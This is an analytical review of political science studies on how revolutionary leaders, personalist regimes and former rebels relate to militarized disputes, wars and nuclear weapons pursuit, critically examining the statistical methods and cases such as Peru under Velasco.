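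Most petrostates are in the Middle East, and Colgan acknowledges that the evidence is strongest there. But he expects the finding to apply elsewhere, because no established theory explains why the politics of oil should differ by region and because Venezuela, Congo and Sudan seem to fit. Venezuela illustrates the finding more than it tests it, since Chávez came to power in 1999, only two years before the data end, and the 2008 crisis with Colombia, when Venezuela mobilised troops, did not lead to war. The contrast between states within the Middle East is better evidence, because features shared by the whole region cannot explain it. However, the revolutionary states there also differ from the monarchies in their relations with the United States.

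Colgan has continued to defend the argument. *Is oil behind the U.S. attack on Iran*, an essay in Good Authority, repeats that petrostates are more likely to instigate conflicts between states. It names Iraq under Saddam, Iran under the ayatollahs, Libya under Qaddafi and Venezuela under Chávez, the same few countries that dominated the original discussion.

The yearly rates also count a threat and an invasion equally. Colgan's check on disputes in which a state used force only partly solves this problem, because seizing a fishing boat can count as using force in these data. Another check kept disputes that scored at least two on the five-point hostility scale, but this removes very little because a threat alone scores two. The results were also broadly similar with the International Crisis Behavior data, which cover confrontations that leaders saw as serious threats with a heightened chance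 of fighting, so trivial disputes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Still, 0.39 disputes a year does not mean 0.39 wars a year, and the rates do not show that revolutionary petrostates start wars three or four times as often as other states.

### The leader or the revolution?

In *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (World Politics, 2013), Colgan tried to separate the leader's influence from that of the revolution itself. Earlier scholars had mostly treated a revolution as an event that makes conflict more likely for some time afterwards. But some revolutionary states fight only during the revolution and just after it, while others keep entering conflicts for decades.

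Colgan attributes the long-lasting conflicts to selection, arguing that revolutions bring to office risk-tolerant leaders with a strong ambition to change the status quo, and that those leaders stay after the upheaval has passed. He therefore distinguishes revolutionary leaders from revolutions as events in both the theory and the data.

If the upheaval is responsible for the disputes, they should be most common in the first few years and then decline, whoever is in charge. If the leader is responsible, they should continue while the leader remains in office and become less common under a successor who did not lead the revolution. As a check in the 2010 study, Colgan repeated the analysis using each country's characteristics from the previous year, so that a government's first year in power no longer counted as revolutionary. The results held, so they do not depend on disputes that broke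 out in the year of the takeover.

China shows why individual cases rarely settle the question. Chinese forces fought India in 1962 and Soviet troops in 1969, long after the 1949 revolution but while Mao was still in power, which fits the explanation based on the leader. China also invaded Vietnam in 1979, three years after Mao's death. But Deng Xiaoping, by then the country's most powerful figure, had been a senior political officer in the civil war that brought Mao to power, so China still had a leader with a revolutionary past.

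An effect that lasts as long as a leader stays in power may not come from the leader's personality. Colgan found, when extending the data to 2004, that revolutionary leaders tend to be younger than others, so age might play a part. Colgan and Lucas point out that revolutionary leaders have also publicly committed to a lasting change in policy. Even a cautious leader may find it hard to back down after promising to confront a foreign enemy. Weak institutions can also last as long as a leader's rule, which makes it difficult to tell whether the leader likes risk or just faces few constraints.

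## Revolutions that end in one-man rule

*Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2015) compares revolutions that left one person in control with revolutions that left power in the hands of a party, an army or a committee. This comparison is one way to separate a leader's taste for risk from a lack of constraints. Colgan and Weeks use it to explain why some revolutions lead to conflict with other states and others do not. They focus on the kind of government a revolution leaves behind, while earlier work had looked mainly at relations between states.

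On one account, revolutions tend to bring risk-tolerant leaders to power, but these leaders are most dangerous when nobody can stop them. Revolutions often end in personalist regimes, which can lead to more disputes in two ways. In any given year, the leader can take a gamble that colleagues oppose, because they cannot veto it or punish the leader if it fails. The leader is also hard to remove, and so has more years in which to gamble.

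Iraq and Uganda are examples. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in July 1979, purged the ruling party within days and invaded Iran fourteen months later. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 and sent troops into Tanzania in 1978. The Tanzanian army drove Amin out the following year.

### Pairs of states after a revolution

Colgan and Weeks use data on pairs of states from 1946 to 2000, with one observation per pair per year. They treat a revolution as recent for ten years after it occurs. Using pairs lets researchers adjust for features of a relationship, such as a shared border or an alliance, that a count of one country's disputes leaves out.

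In one worked example, a state with neither a recent revolution nor a personalist regime has a 4.8 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year. After a revolution that did not produce a personalist regime, the chance is 8.2 percent. With both, it is about 13.4 percent, or 2.8 times the baseline.

These percentages are too high for most pairs of states. Colgan's rate of 0.11 disputes a year for an ordinary state covers all its opponents, so a 4.8 percent chance of a dispute with just one opponent implies that the two states have unusually strong reasons to clash. The ratios are more informative than the percentages.

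A revolution without personalism still raises the chance of a dispute by about 70 percent, so personalism cannot be the whole explanation. The leader's ambitions, the upheaval itself or the hostility of other states could account for the rest. Weeks found in 2012 that personalist dictators in general are more likely to start disputes than some other kinds of autocrat, so part of the further rise from 8.2 to 13.4 percent might appear in any personalist regime, even one that had never had a revolution. The rise therefore does not show that personalism is especially dangerous after a revolution.

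Personalist regimes account for 71 percent of the disputes started by states with a recent revolution. This is consistent with the worked scenario, in which a personalist regime is about 1.6 times as likely to start a dispute as another post-revolutionary regime. At that ratio, personalist regimes would start 71 percent of the disputes if they made up about 60 percent of the observations. The large share may therefore partly reflect how often revolutions end in one-man rule.

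### More years in power

Revolutionary leaders last an average of 13.2 years in personalist regimes and 8.0 years in others. Multiplying these figures by the yearly chances in the scenario gives a rough idea of how the two effects combine:

| Regime after the revolution | Yearly chance of starting a dispute | Average years in office | Expected years with a new dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 13.4% | 13.2 | 1.8 |
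| Other | 8.2% | 8.0 | 0.7 |

On these figures, personalist revolutionaries start disputes with this opponent in about 2.7 times as many years as other revolutionary leaders do. Their longer time in office contributes about as much to the difference as their higher yearly risk. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same throughout a leader's rule, but the ten-year window doesn't cover later years.

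The two effects also overlap in the data. If a revolutionary leader falls after seven years, the next three years still count as following a recent revolution, but someone else is making the decisions. Leaders outside personalist regimes fall sooner, so successors probably govern for more of the ten-year window in those countries. The lower yearly risk there may partly reflect the original leader's absence, not only the constraints on that leader while in office.

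It is also unclear whether personalism causes leaders to last longer. It takes time to fill the army and the police with loyal followers, so a leader who survives for a decade has more opportunity to build a personalist regime than one who falls after two years. Age may also matter. Colgan noted that revolutionary leaders are relatively young, and the youngest have more years ahead in which to acquire complete control.

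### Peru under Velasco

Colgan and Weeks contrast Iraq and Uganda with Peru, where General Juan Velasco Alvarado overthrew an elected president in October 1968. Five generals and four colonels had prepared the coup, according to Urrutia Bravo's *La crisis militar entre Chile y Perú (1974-1975)* (2024). Officers close to Velasco had fought left-wing guerrillas in the 1960s, and the poverty they saw in the countryside convinced them that the guerrillas had a just cause. The new government took over a large American-owned oil company within a week and began a sweeping land reform the next year.

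Peru also had a grievance against Chile, which had taken territory from it in the War of the Pacific (1879–83). The CIA's *Peru*, a secret report from September 1974, describes regaining this land by war as a traditional part of Peruvian military doctrine. The officers wanted to correct the "disgrace" before the war's centenary in 1979. Peru had bought about 150 Soviet tanks, and as many as 120 had arrived by then. Relations had worsened since September 1973, when Augusto Pinochet's anti-communist junta took power in Chile.

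In Colgan and Weeks's account, Velasco planned a war to recover the lost territory, but this ended when fellow officers removed him in August 1975. Saddam and Amin had no colleagues with the power to remove them. If this account is right, Peru's institutions prevented a war that its revolutionary leader wanted.

However, the evidence that Velasco was about to attack is weak. The official minutes of his cabinet are lost, but the historian Antonio Zapata examined surviving drafts in a chapter of *La frontera disputada* (Panfichi and Venero, 2017). The drafts contain no plan for an offensive against Chile. The ministers were afraid that Chile would attack Peru. Chile was negotiating to give landlocked Bolivia a corridor to the sea, partly through land that had once been Peruvian, and a 1929 treaty required Chile to consult Peru first. In July 1975 the head of Peru's joint command, General Óscar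 Vargas Prieto, warned that Chile might go to war if Peru refused.

A week later, military planners gave the cabinet a pessimistic assessment. They expected a war to be short because both sides would quickly run out of supplies. Brazil and the United States could resupply Chile, whereas Peru would depend on a less secure supply line from the Soviet Union. The planners expected Peru to be on the defensive and thought Chile could attack at any time.

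Velasco's government then sent two missions to Bolivia. General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, the prime minister, led the second. There he met two senior Chilean generals, who staked their careers on a promise that Chile would not attack. The Chileans had themselves feared a Peruvian attack. The two sides agreed to hold talks with Bolivia in Lima on reducing tension. Because all this happened before Morales Bermúdez overthrew Velasco on 29 August, Zapata calls it a myth that the coup prevented a war.

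Cabinet minutes cannot rule out a plan that Velasco discussed only with a few trusted officers, but other evidence suggests that war was unlikely. In 1974 the CIA judged that the chances of either side deliberately starting a war in the next year or two were "not great". Urrutia Bravo reports the historian Joaquín Fermandois's view that Peru may never have intended to fight and that its threats may have served to strengthen the revolution at home, but presents the crisis as a success for Chilean deterrence. If Chile did deter an attack, Peru's domestic institutions may not have prevented it.

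The reasons for the coup were also largely domestic. *Velasco Alvarado, Juan*, a biographical entry on a University of São Paulo website, describes a government isolated by its authoritarian methods and opposed by parties, unions and foreign investors. Velasco had been seriously ill since 1973. The economy was in trouble, the navy was divided, and a police strike early in 1975 had led to riots in Lima in which about a hundred people died. Velasco later accused Morales Bermúdez and Vargas Prieto of conspiring together. Zapata suspects that the two used the alarm about Chile as cover for the plot.

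Peru is better evidence for the claim that colleagues can shorten a revolutionary's rule. Velasco ruled for just under seven years, slightly less than the average for revolutionary leaders outside personalist regimes. The minutes show that he settled disagreements among ministers but did not treat them as mere servants, at least until his illness in 1973. They also show planners telling the government that Peru was in a poor position to fight a war, which a ruler might never hear if his subordinates were afraid to bring him bad news.

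But shared power restrains a leader only if the others who hold it are more cautious. According to the CIA, the idea of fighting Chile belonged to the whole Peruvian army, not just to Velasco. If the planners had thought they could win, a committee of generals might not have prevented war.

Peru also shows how hard it is to tell whether anyone can remove a leader who is still in power. In September 1974 the CIA reported that the three service chiefs would choose Velasco's successor, which suggests that power was shared. But it also reported that officers personally loyal to Velasco held the important troop commands and that a forced removal was unlikely. It thought Morales Bermúdez and the other moderates were too weak to risk a confrontation. Less than a year later, Morales Bermúdez was president. If Velasco had stayed in power for another decade, historians might now call his government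 a personalist regime. Researchers who classify regimes with hindsight therefore risk calling some leaders unconstrained because they lasted, and then finding that unconstrained leaders last longer.

### Did conflict create the one-man regimes?

Conflict can also help create one-man rule. A leader facing a foreign enemy can ban opposition, dismiss officers as traitors and expand the secret police. If this often happens after revolutions, the disputes may lead to personalist regimes rather than result from them.

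Colgan and Weeks tested for this and concluded that it does not explain their finding. The timing in their two examples supports them but cannot settle the matter. Saddam purged the party before invading Iran, and Amin had ruled for more than seven years before the invasion of Tanzania. Recording the type of regime before each dispute deals with the simplest form of the problem, but hostility may build up over years, and a leader may take more power in response long before the dispute begins.

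Personalism and conflict may also share a cause, which a check on timing would not reveal. A leader willing to purge an entire party leadership may also be more willing than most people to invade a neighbour. One-man rule would then partly result from the leader's willingness to take risks, and the difference between 8.2 and 13.4 percent would overstate the effect of removing constraints. The same problem arises if a serious foreign threat leads a country both to concentrate power and to fight.

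Colgan and Weeks also ran models with one observation per country per year, instead of using pairs of countries. The results are less statistically significant in these models. The effect is not necessarily smaller, because having fewer observations makes any estimate less precise. But data on pairs can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. If Iraq is paired with each of 150 other states in a single year, it supplies 150 observations, all involving the same ruler and the same regime. Adjusting the margins of error for this repetition does not add revolutions to the data, and the comparison divides an already short list of revolutionary governments into those that became personalist regimes and those that did not.

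## Former rebels and the start of military disputes

Former rebels are a much larger group than Colgan's revolutionary leaders. The main evidence on how often former rebels start disputes comes from *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam 2014), which covers more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Horowitz and Stam focused mainly on service in regular armies, but they concluded that former rebels are also among the leaders most likely to start disputes and wars.

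The figures below come from Horowitz and Stam's August 2012 draft of the same article, which has a long appendix. They differ somewhat from the published figures.

### The effect on disputes

Horowitz and Stam's main model covers 1875 to 2001, when the dispute data available to them ended, and includes 10,683 observations of 2,124 leaders. Each observation is one leader in one year, except that a leader with several disputes in a year has a row for each, and a peaceful year with more than one leader includes only the one who served longest. These adjustments slightly over-represent years of conflict, though Horowitz and Stam report that this does not change the results.

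Former rebels again include people who took part in coups, and the comparison group is all other leaders, including career soldiers. The model controls for the leader's military service, age and time in office, and for the country's power, whether it is a strict autocracy, and whether another state has challenged it in the past five years.

Without controls, former rebels started a dispute in 21.9 percent of their leader-years, compared with 15.4 percent for all leaders, which implies about 12 percent for leaders without a rebel past. With controls, the estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year is about 11 percent for a leader without a rebel past and 17 percent for a former rebel. Horowitz and Stam put the increase at 58 percent. Military service without combat raises the chance by almost as much, 55 percent.

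Even at a rate of 17 percent a year, a former rebel starts no dispute in about five years out of six. Ellis, Horowitz and Stam (2016) stress in *What motivates leaders to go to war* that their findings show only what is more likely on average.

Horowitz and Stam also report that the results held when they counted only disputes in which someone died. Minor disputes, such as those over fishing rights, are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

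Horowitz and Stam found no sign that a rebel past matters most in autocracies, as would be expected if former rebels start disputes because nobody restrains them. The estimated effect was slightly smaller in strict autocracies, but the difference was well within the margin of error. This result does not contradict Colgan and Weeks, because Horowitz and Stam measured autocracy as a low score on a democracy scale, which does not separate a personalist dictator from a ruler who answers to a party committee.

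### The effect on wars

The evidence on wars is weaker. In the main model, former rebels have about 1.3 times the odds of starting a war as other leaders, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. It becomes statistically significant when Horowitz and Stam leave out the variables for past victories and defeats. It is also significant, with an odds ratio of about 1.8, in a model that keeps those variables and adds controls such as major-power status and the number of borders.

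Wars are rare, so small changes to the model can shift the estimate considerably. Horowitz and Stam wrote in the draft that the finding on rebels seemed "more relevant" to disputes than to wars.

### Winners and losers

The variables for past victories and defeats bear on whether leaders learn from success to trust force. Horowitz and Stam expected leaders with a military success behind them to start more disputes. In simplified form, their model is:

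log odds of starting a dispute = a + b₁(rebel) + b₂(rebel win) + b₃(rebel loss) + controls

Everyone who won or lost a rebel war is also a former rebel, so the full effect for a winner is b₁ + b₂, and for a loser b₁ + b₃. The coefficient b₁ alone describes former rebels with neither a win nor a loss on record. Adding the draft's coefficients in this way gives the following odds ratios, each compared with a similar leader who was never a rebel:

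| Rebel past | Starting a dispute | Starting a war |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded win or loss | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Won a rebel war | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Lost a rebel war | 2.1 | 1.1 |

For disputes, the losers look more aggressive than the winners, contrary to what Horowitz and Stam expected. The unadjusted figures show the same pattern. A new dispute occurred in 36 percent of leader-years for losers and 24 percent for winners. But neither b₂ nor b₃ is statistically significant in the main dispute model, and b₃ changes sign when the controls change. The losers account for only about 330 leader-years, so a few unusually belligerent leaders could produce the high rate.

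The clearest result for wars is the coefficient for a rebel victory, which is statistically significant and changes little in two other versions of the model. This fits the idea that success teaches leaders to rely on force, at least when the risks are greatest. But there could be other explanations, since someone who has won a civil war may take office with a large, experienced army and may be a better commander than someone who lost. Horowitz and Stam do not report a direct test of winners against losers in the draft, so the difference between them in the table is suggestive at most.

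The coding also makes this a poor test of learning. A victory or defeat counts only if the conflict appears on the Correlates of War Project's list of wars. Qaddafi took power in 1969 in a coup that met almost no resistance, so it does not count as a rebel victory even though it succeeded completely. The "no recorded win or loss" group therefore includes many people who used force successfully. A better test would record whether each rebellion achieved its aim, whatever its size.

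Winners also stay in power longer. They make up 8.4 percent of leader-years in the draft, nearly twice their share of leaders in Carter and Smith's version of the data. The two shares are much closer for losers. A winner can therefore start a war and still have a low yearly rate, for example by starting only one in twenty years.

### Do violent countries produce both rebels and disputes?

A country with a history of violence is likely to have more former rebels in politics, and may also have more disputes with its neighbours. If so, a leader's rebel past could predict disputes without causing them. This objection is serious because the share of leaders who had been rebels differs widely by region. It was about 41 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 20 percent in Europe and none in Oceania.

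Horowitz and Stam first reply that decades often pass between a leader's youth and time in office, during which a country's security can change completely. This is a reasonable point about de Gaulle in 1958, but it does not apply to Castro, who went straight from fighting in the mountains into government.

They also ran several other models. The table gives each model's odds ratio for a former rebel, calculated from the draft's coefficients. As before, the ratio applies to former rebels without a recorded win or loss.

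| Model | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.62 | 1.21–2.16 |
| Adding a variable for each country and each year | 1.53 | 1.17–2.00 |
| Adding civil war, revolutionary leadership and irregular entry | 1.44 | 1.11–1.87 |
| Only countries with no dispute in the past five years | 1.46 | 0.97–2.21 |
| Only successors of leaders who died naturally in office | 0.85 | 0.43–1.66 |

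The second model uses fixed effects, as Colgan did, which answers the simplest form of the objection. The effect shrinks only slightly.

But a country's circumstances also change. The fight to found Israel produced leaders such as Ben-Gurion, as well as hostile neighbours and disputed borders. Later Israeli leaders who had never been rebels governed a more established state. Comparing the two groups would therefore not separate the effect of a rebel past from that of the dangers a country faces in its early years. Much the same is true of other states that won independence by fighting.

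The third model accounts for some of these changes by including whether the country had a civil war in the past five years, whether the leader took office irregularly, and whether Colgan classed the leader as revolutionary. A rebel past still predicts disputes, but the other differences are larger. A recent civil war roughly doubles the odds of starting a dispute, and a revolutionary leader has about 2.4 times the odds of an otherwise similar leader. Rebel experience and revolutionary leadership therefore appear to predict disputes separately, and transforming the country predicts more disputes than having rebelled.

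Irregular entry has, if anything, a slightly negative effect once the model includes the other factors. This matches Colgan's finding about leaders who seize power without remaking the country, and it raises the same doubt about whether risk tolerance is a full explanation.

The third model has only 6,488 observations, compared with 10,683 in the main model, and it also adds controls for education, occupation and the country's last war. The fall in the odds ratio from 1.62 to 1.44 therefore doesn't isolate how much civil war and revolution explain.

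Restricting the data to countries with no dispute in the past five years tests whether the pattern depends on countries that are constantly in disputes. The odds ratio is similar to the others, but the smaller sample makes it less certain, and its confidence interval just includes 1.

The last model comes closest to an experiment because it looks at leaders who took office after their predecessors died of natural causes. The timing of such a death has little to do with the country's foreign relations, and the established successor takes over, as Harry Truman did when Roosevelt died in 1945. Voters or party elites have had less chance to choose the successor for the dangers of the moment. Horowitz and Stam identified 183 leaders who died of natural causes and studied only successors who took office under the normal rules. Military service without combat still had a strong effect, but a rebel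 past had no detectable effect.

Horowitz and Stam say this is to be expected, because the design excludes nearly all former rebels. The wide interval supports their explanation, because it is compatible with a rebel past halving the odds and also, just barely, with the effect in the main model. The test does not refute the link between rebellion and disputes, but the method best suited to addressing the objection provides no support for that link.

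In the draft paper, Horowitz and Stam also matched leaders who had served in an army with similar leaders who had not, and used conscription laws to predict who would have served. They did not match former rebels with similar non-rebels in either step, and included rebellion only as a control variable. The case for a causal effect of military service therefore rests on a wider range of methods than the case for an effect of rebellion.

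The margins of error are also a problem, because the main model allows for repeated observations of the same leader but treats different leaders of one country, such as Tito's successors in Yugoslavia, as independent. Horowitz and Stam ran a check that grouped the data by country and described the results as entirely consistent with their other results, but the draft's table for that check has no figure for former rebels.

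Together, these tests make it unlikely that permanent differences between countries explain the whole pattern. They don't show how much of it comes from temporary dangers that both bring former rebels to power and cause disputes.

### Who the opponent is

Former rebels might also end up in disputes because other states provoke them. To test this, Horowitz and Stam analysed pairs of states, recording the background of the leader on each side. In this analysis, the effect of being a former rebel on starting disputes was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.20 and an interval from 0.99 to 1.47. Former rebels' odds of being the target of a dispute were about 17 percent lower than those of other leaders.

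This is evidence against the idea that foreign hostility explains their record. Colgan, by contrast, found that revolutionary governments were more often on the defending side. This may be because other states fear a revolution but pay less attention to whether a leader was once a rebel. Former rebels who had won a war were an exception in Horowitz and Stam's data, since other states challenged them about as often as they challenged leaders with no rebel past.

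The similarity between two leaders may also matter. *Leader similarity and international conflict*, a later study that uses the LEAD data, covers pairs of states from 1946 to 2004. Leaders with more similar backgrounds were significantly less likely to have disputes with each other at every level of hostility. The proposed reason is that shared experiences make people trust one another more. The similarity measure combines many traits, so it does not show that two former rebels get along. But if the explanation is right, the effect of a rebel past may depend partly on who governs the other country.

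### The argument in *Why Leaders Fight*

In chapter 4 of their book, Horowitz and colleagues apply the same approach to participants in violent movements and coups. They argue that leaders such as Mao and Qaddafi are less inhibited about using force because of both their personal beliefs about what violence can achieve and the circumstances that put them in power.

The statistical evidence supports the point about circumstances better than the point about beliefs. The effect remains after controlling for civil war and irregular entry into office, which suggests that circumstances of those kinds do not fully explain it. But the data record what leaders did before taking office, not what they believed. A yes-or-no variable cannot distinguish a former rebel who trusts violence from one who enjoys risk or one who still commands a loyal militia.

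Other parts of a leader's past also predict disputes, sometimes for no obvious reason. In the draft's model with a variable for each country and year, leaders who had worked in a creative occupation had about 1.7 times the odds of starting a dispute, a slightly larger effect than that of a rebel past, and former teachers had about 1.4 times the odds. Horowitz and Stam had no theory that predicted either result, and a model with so many occupations will probably produce a few associations by chance. The result for rebels is more credible because they had a reason to expect it. Even so, the size of the coefficient alone cannot show that taking part in a rebellion changed these leaders.

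Some experiences do not seem to matter. Horowitz and colleagues found no relationship between a leader's education and conflict, although one might expect educated leaders to prefer peaceful settlements.

In *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of the book, Serwer (2016) objected that the book should have been unnecessary because everyone already knows that leaders matter in decisions to go to war. That is a fair comment on the general thesis, but the claim about former rebels is more specific and could have been false. For instance, former rebels might have been more cautious abroad because many of them still face armed opponents at home. Horowitz and Stam raised this possibility in the draft, but their results suggest the opposite.

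## Former rebels and the pursuit of nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that former rebels are much more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, even though this commits a country to years of expense and danger, which starting a dispute need not do. The evidence is more limited than it is for disputes, because few leaders have tried to build nuclear weapons. Of the 6,949 leader-years in their main sample, only 214, or 3.1 percent, involve pursuit.

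The detailed figures below come from the study's October 2013 manuscript. The estimates published in the Journal of Politics in 2015 appear to be slightly smaller.

### The leaders who sought the bomb

The table gives Fuhrmann and Horowitz's full list of 41 leaders and the years each pursued nuclear weapons. A country leaves the data once it has built a weapon, so Mao's years of pursuit end in 1963 and de Gaulle's in 1959.

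| Country | Former rebels | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1975–79: Ernesto Geisel | 1979–85: João Figueiredo; 1985–90: José Sarney; 1990: Fernando Collor de Mello |
| Britain | None | 1945 and 1951: Winston Churchill; 1945–51: Clement Attlee |
| China | 1956–63: Mao Zedong | None |
| France | 1954–55: Pierre Mendès France; 1955–56: Edgar Faure; 1956–57: Guy Mollet; 1957: Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury; 1957–58: Félix Gaillard; 1958: Pierre Pflimlin; 1958–59: Charles de Gaulle | None |
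| India | 1964–66: Lal Bahadur Shastri; 1966: Gulzarilal Nanda | 1966 and 1972–84: Indira Gandhi; 1984–86: Rajiv Gandhi |
| Iran | 1989–97: Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani | 1997–2000: Mohammad Khatami |
| Iraq | 1976–79: Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr; 1979–91: Saddam Hussein | None |
| Israel | 1955–63: David Ben-Gurion; 1963–66: Levi Eshkol | None |
| Libya | 1970–2000: Muammar Qaddafi | None |
| North Korea | 1980–94: Kim Il-sung | 1994–2000: Kim Jong-il |
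| Pakistan | 1977–86: Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq | 1972–77: Zulfikar Ali Bhutto |
| South Africa | 1974–78: John Vorster | 1978: P. W. Botha |
| South Korea | 1970–75: Park Chung-hee | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–48: Joseph Stalin | None |
| United States | None | 1945: Franklin Roosevelt |
| Yugoslavia | 1953–62: Josip Broz Tito; 1982–83: Petar Stambolić; 1983–84: Mika Špiljak; 1984–85: Veselin Đuranović; 1985–86: Radovan Vlajković; 1986–87: Sinan Hasani; 1987: Lazar Mojsov | None |

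In 13 of the 16 countries, a former rebel was in charge when the listed pursuit began. The exceptions are Britain, Pakistan and the United States. Former rebels account for 36 percent of all leader-years, so if they were no more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, one would expect them to have been in charge in about six of the 16. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also note that every country except Britain and the United States had a former rebel in power at some point during its pursuit. This is weaker evidence, because a programme that lasts many years is likely to span several governments.

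Going by the dates in the table, 23 of the 41 leaders inherited a programme. They include eight of the 12 leaders without a rebel past, such as Khatami and Kim Jong-il, and 15 of the 29 former rebels. Continuing a programme is a less drastic step than starting one, so not every leader on the list made a bold decision.

Former rebels account for nearly three-quarters of all the leader-years in the table in which a leader pursued nuclear weapons. Pursuit was uncommon even among former rebels, occurring in roughly 6 percent of their leader-years, compared with a little over 1 percent for other leaders. The gap appears throughout the period. In the 1980s, for example, 8.42 percent of former rebels' leader-years involved pursuit, compared with 2.15 percent for other leaders.

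### How 4 percent becomes 25 percent

The main statistical model is a logistic regression. In simplified form, it is:

log odds of pursuit = a + 2.089(rebel) + controls

A leader's rebel past multiplies the odds that a country pursues nuclear weapons by about 8.1 (e^2.089), whatever the country's other circumstances. To find the effect on a particular country's probability of pursuit, one converts that probability into odds, multiplies by 8.1 and converts the result back.

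| | Probability without a rebel past | Odds | Odds × 8.1 | Probability with a rebel past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average country | 4% | 0.04/0.96 = 0.042 | 0.34 | 0.34/1.34 = 25% |
| West Germany, 1974 | 28% | 0.28/0.72 = 0.389 | 3.14 | 3.14/4.14 = 76% |

The relative risk of 6.42 for the average country comes from the unrounded probabilities.

In their summary of the published article, Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that having a former rebel in place of President Leonid Kuchma would have raised Ukraine's probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in 1994 from 9 to 38 percent. That increase implies an odds ratio of about 6.2. An odds ratio of 8.1 would have raised the probability to 44 percent, so the published model probably has a somewhat smaller coefficient.

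The summary also names Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, among the former rebels who pursued nuclear weapons, while the manuscript lists Iran's presidents. If the published data treat Khamenei as Iran's leader from 1989, the years of pursuit under President Khatami would be attributed to a former rebel.

The manuscript cites Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as further support. All three gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, and none of their first leaders had been a rebel. This is weak evidence because no former rebel inherited Soviet weapons, so there is no comparison group. The three governments also lacked full control of the weapons, since Moscow held the launch codes. The manuscript also mixes up Stanislav Shushkevich, who led Belarus, and Leonid Kravchuk, who led Ukraine.

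### Why the modelled gap is larger than the raw one

Over the whole period, the raw gap between former rebels and other leaders is about five percentage points, but the modelled gap is about 21. Much of the difference comes from a variable that counts how many years a leader has been in office without pursuing the bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz set this counter to zero when they calculated the 25 and 4 percent, so the figures describe a leader's first year. The coefficients imply that the odds of pursuit fall by 88 percent after just one year without it:

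| Years in office without pursuit | Other leader | Former rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

West Germany's 28 percent also applies to a leader's first year in office, because Helmut Schmidt became chancellor in May 1974. A year later, with nothing else changed, the model's estimate would be about 4 percent for Schmidt and 27 percent for a former rebel who had not yet pursued nuclear weapons.

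Twenty-five percent is too high an estimate of the chance that a former rebel will start a programme, even in the leader's first year. The counter does not advance while a leader is pursuing the bomb, so the leader-years at zero include both new leaders deciding whether to start a programme and leaders continuing one. Rafsanjani, for instance, began pursuing the bomb in the year he took office and stays at zero until 1997.

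Given one leader-year with pursuit of nuclear weapons and one without, chosen at random, the model assigns the higher probability to the one with pursuit 97 percent of the time. Much of that success probably comes from identifying programmes that were already under way.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz conclude that a rebel past matters most early in a leader's rule. Their main model does not test this, because it assumes that a rebel past multiplies the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by the same amount, estimated at 8.1, in every year. The percentage-point gap between former rebels and other leaders narrows over time only because all leaders become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

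Timing does not explain why the ratio between the two groups is also larger in the model. When the model includes only a rebel past and the time counter, the odds ratio is 5.0, close to the ratio in the raw data. Adding civil war, irregular entry, democracy and the number of borders lowers it slightly, to 4.5. It reaches 8.1 only when the model also includes these five controls:

- a defence pact with a nuclear superpower
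- membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- agreements to receive civilian nuclear help
- income per head
- openness to trade

About a thousand leader-years drop out at the same step, which may also affect the result.

Some of these controls are strongly related to pursuit. The odds of pursuit are 78 percent lower for countries with a superpower pact and 60 percent lower for members of the treaty. If former rebels tend to govern countries with characteristics that make pursuit unlikely, adjusting for those characteristics will make the effect of a rebel past look larger. Adding strong predictors to a model also tends to increase odds ratios, even if those predictors are unrelated to a leader's past.

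However, a former rebel who distrusts foreign powers may refuse to sign a treaty or a defence pact, so these controls may partly be results of the rebel past. In *Making it Personal*, a study of dictators and nuclear weapons, Way and Weeks (2012) point out that controlling for such results can inflate an estimate as well as shrink it. The odds ratio of 4.5 is a safer guide than 8.1 because it depends less on such controls.

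In a separate analysis, Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that alliances with nuclear powers seemed to restrain other leaders but not former rebels. This fits the explanation that former rebels are reluctant to trust an ally with their country's safety.

### Changing the comparison

Fuhrmann and Horowitz also tested whether the link depends on how they compared leaders. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios.

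| Version | Observations | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 6,949 | 8.1 | 2.9–23 |
| Comparing leaders within the same country | 621 | 10.2 | 3.6–29 |
| Matching leaders in similar circumstances | 4,062 | 12.0 | 2.9–50 |
| Programme starts only | 6,751 | 10.3 | 2.8–38 |
| One observation per leader | 1,175 | 4.2 | 1.2–15 |
| Adding personalist regimes as a control | 6,671 | 7.2 | 2.6–20 |
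| Leaders who took office by regular means only | 5,234 | 5.9 | 2.0–18 |

The link is statistically significant in every version, but the confidence intervals are wide. The main model is compatible with a rebel past tripling the odds or multiplying them by more than 20. The differences between the versions are small compared with this uncertainty, so the matched estimate of 12 is not good evidence that the effect is larger than 8.

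The fixed-effects version compares leaders within the same country. A country that never sought the bomb adds no information, so 91 percent of the sample drops out. The odds ratio does not shrink, which makes it hard to attribute the link to permanent features of a country, such as its location. But the American and British programmes, the two clearest exceptions to the pattern, must also drop out, because the data contain no year in which either country had neither a bomb nor a programme to build one.

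North Korea, one of the remaining countries, does not fit the pattern. Kim Il-sung, a former anti-Japanese guerrilla, ruled for more than 30 years before the data list the country as pursuing nuclear weapons. Kim Jong-il, who had never been a rebel, pursued them in every year of his rule that the data cover.

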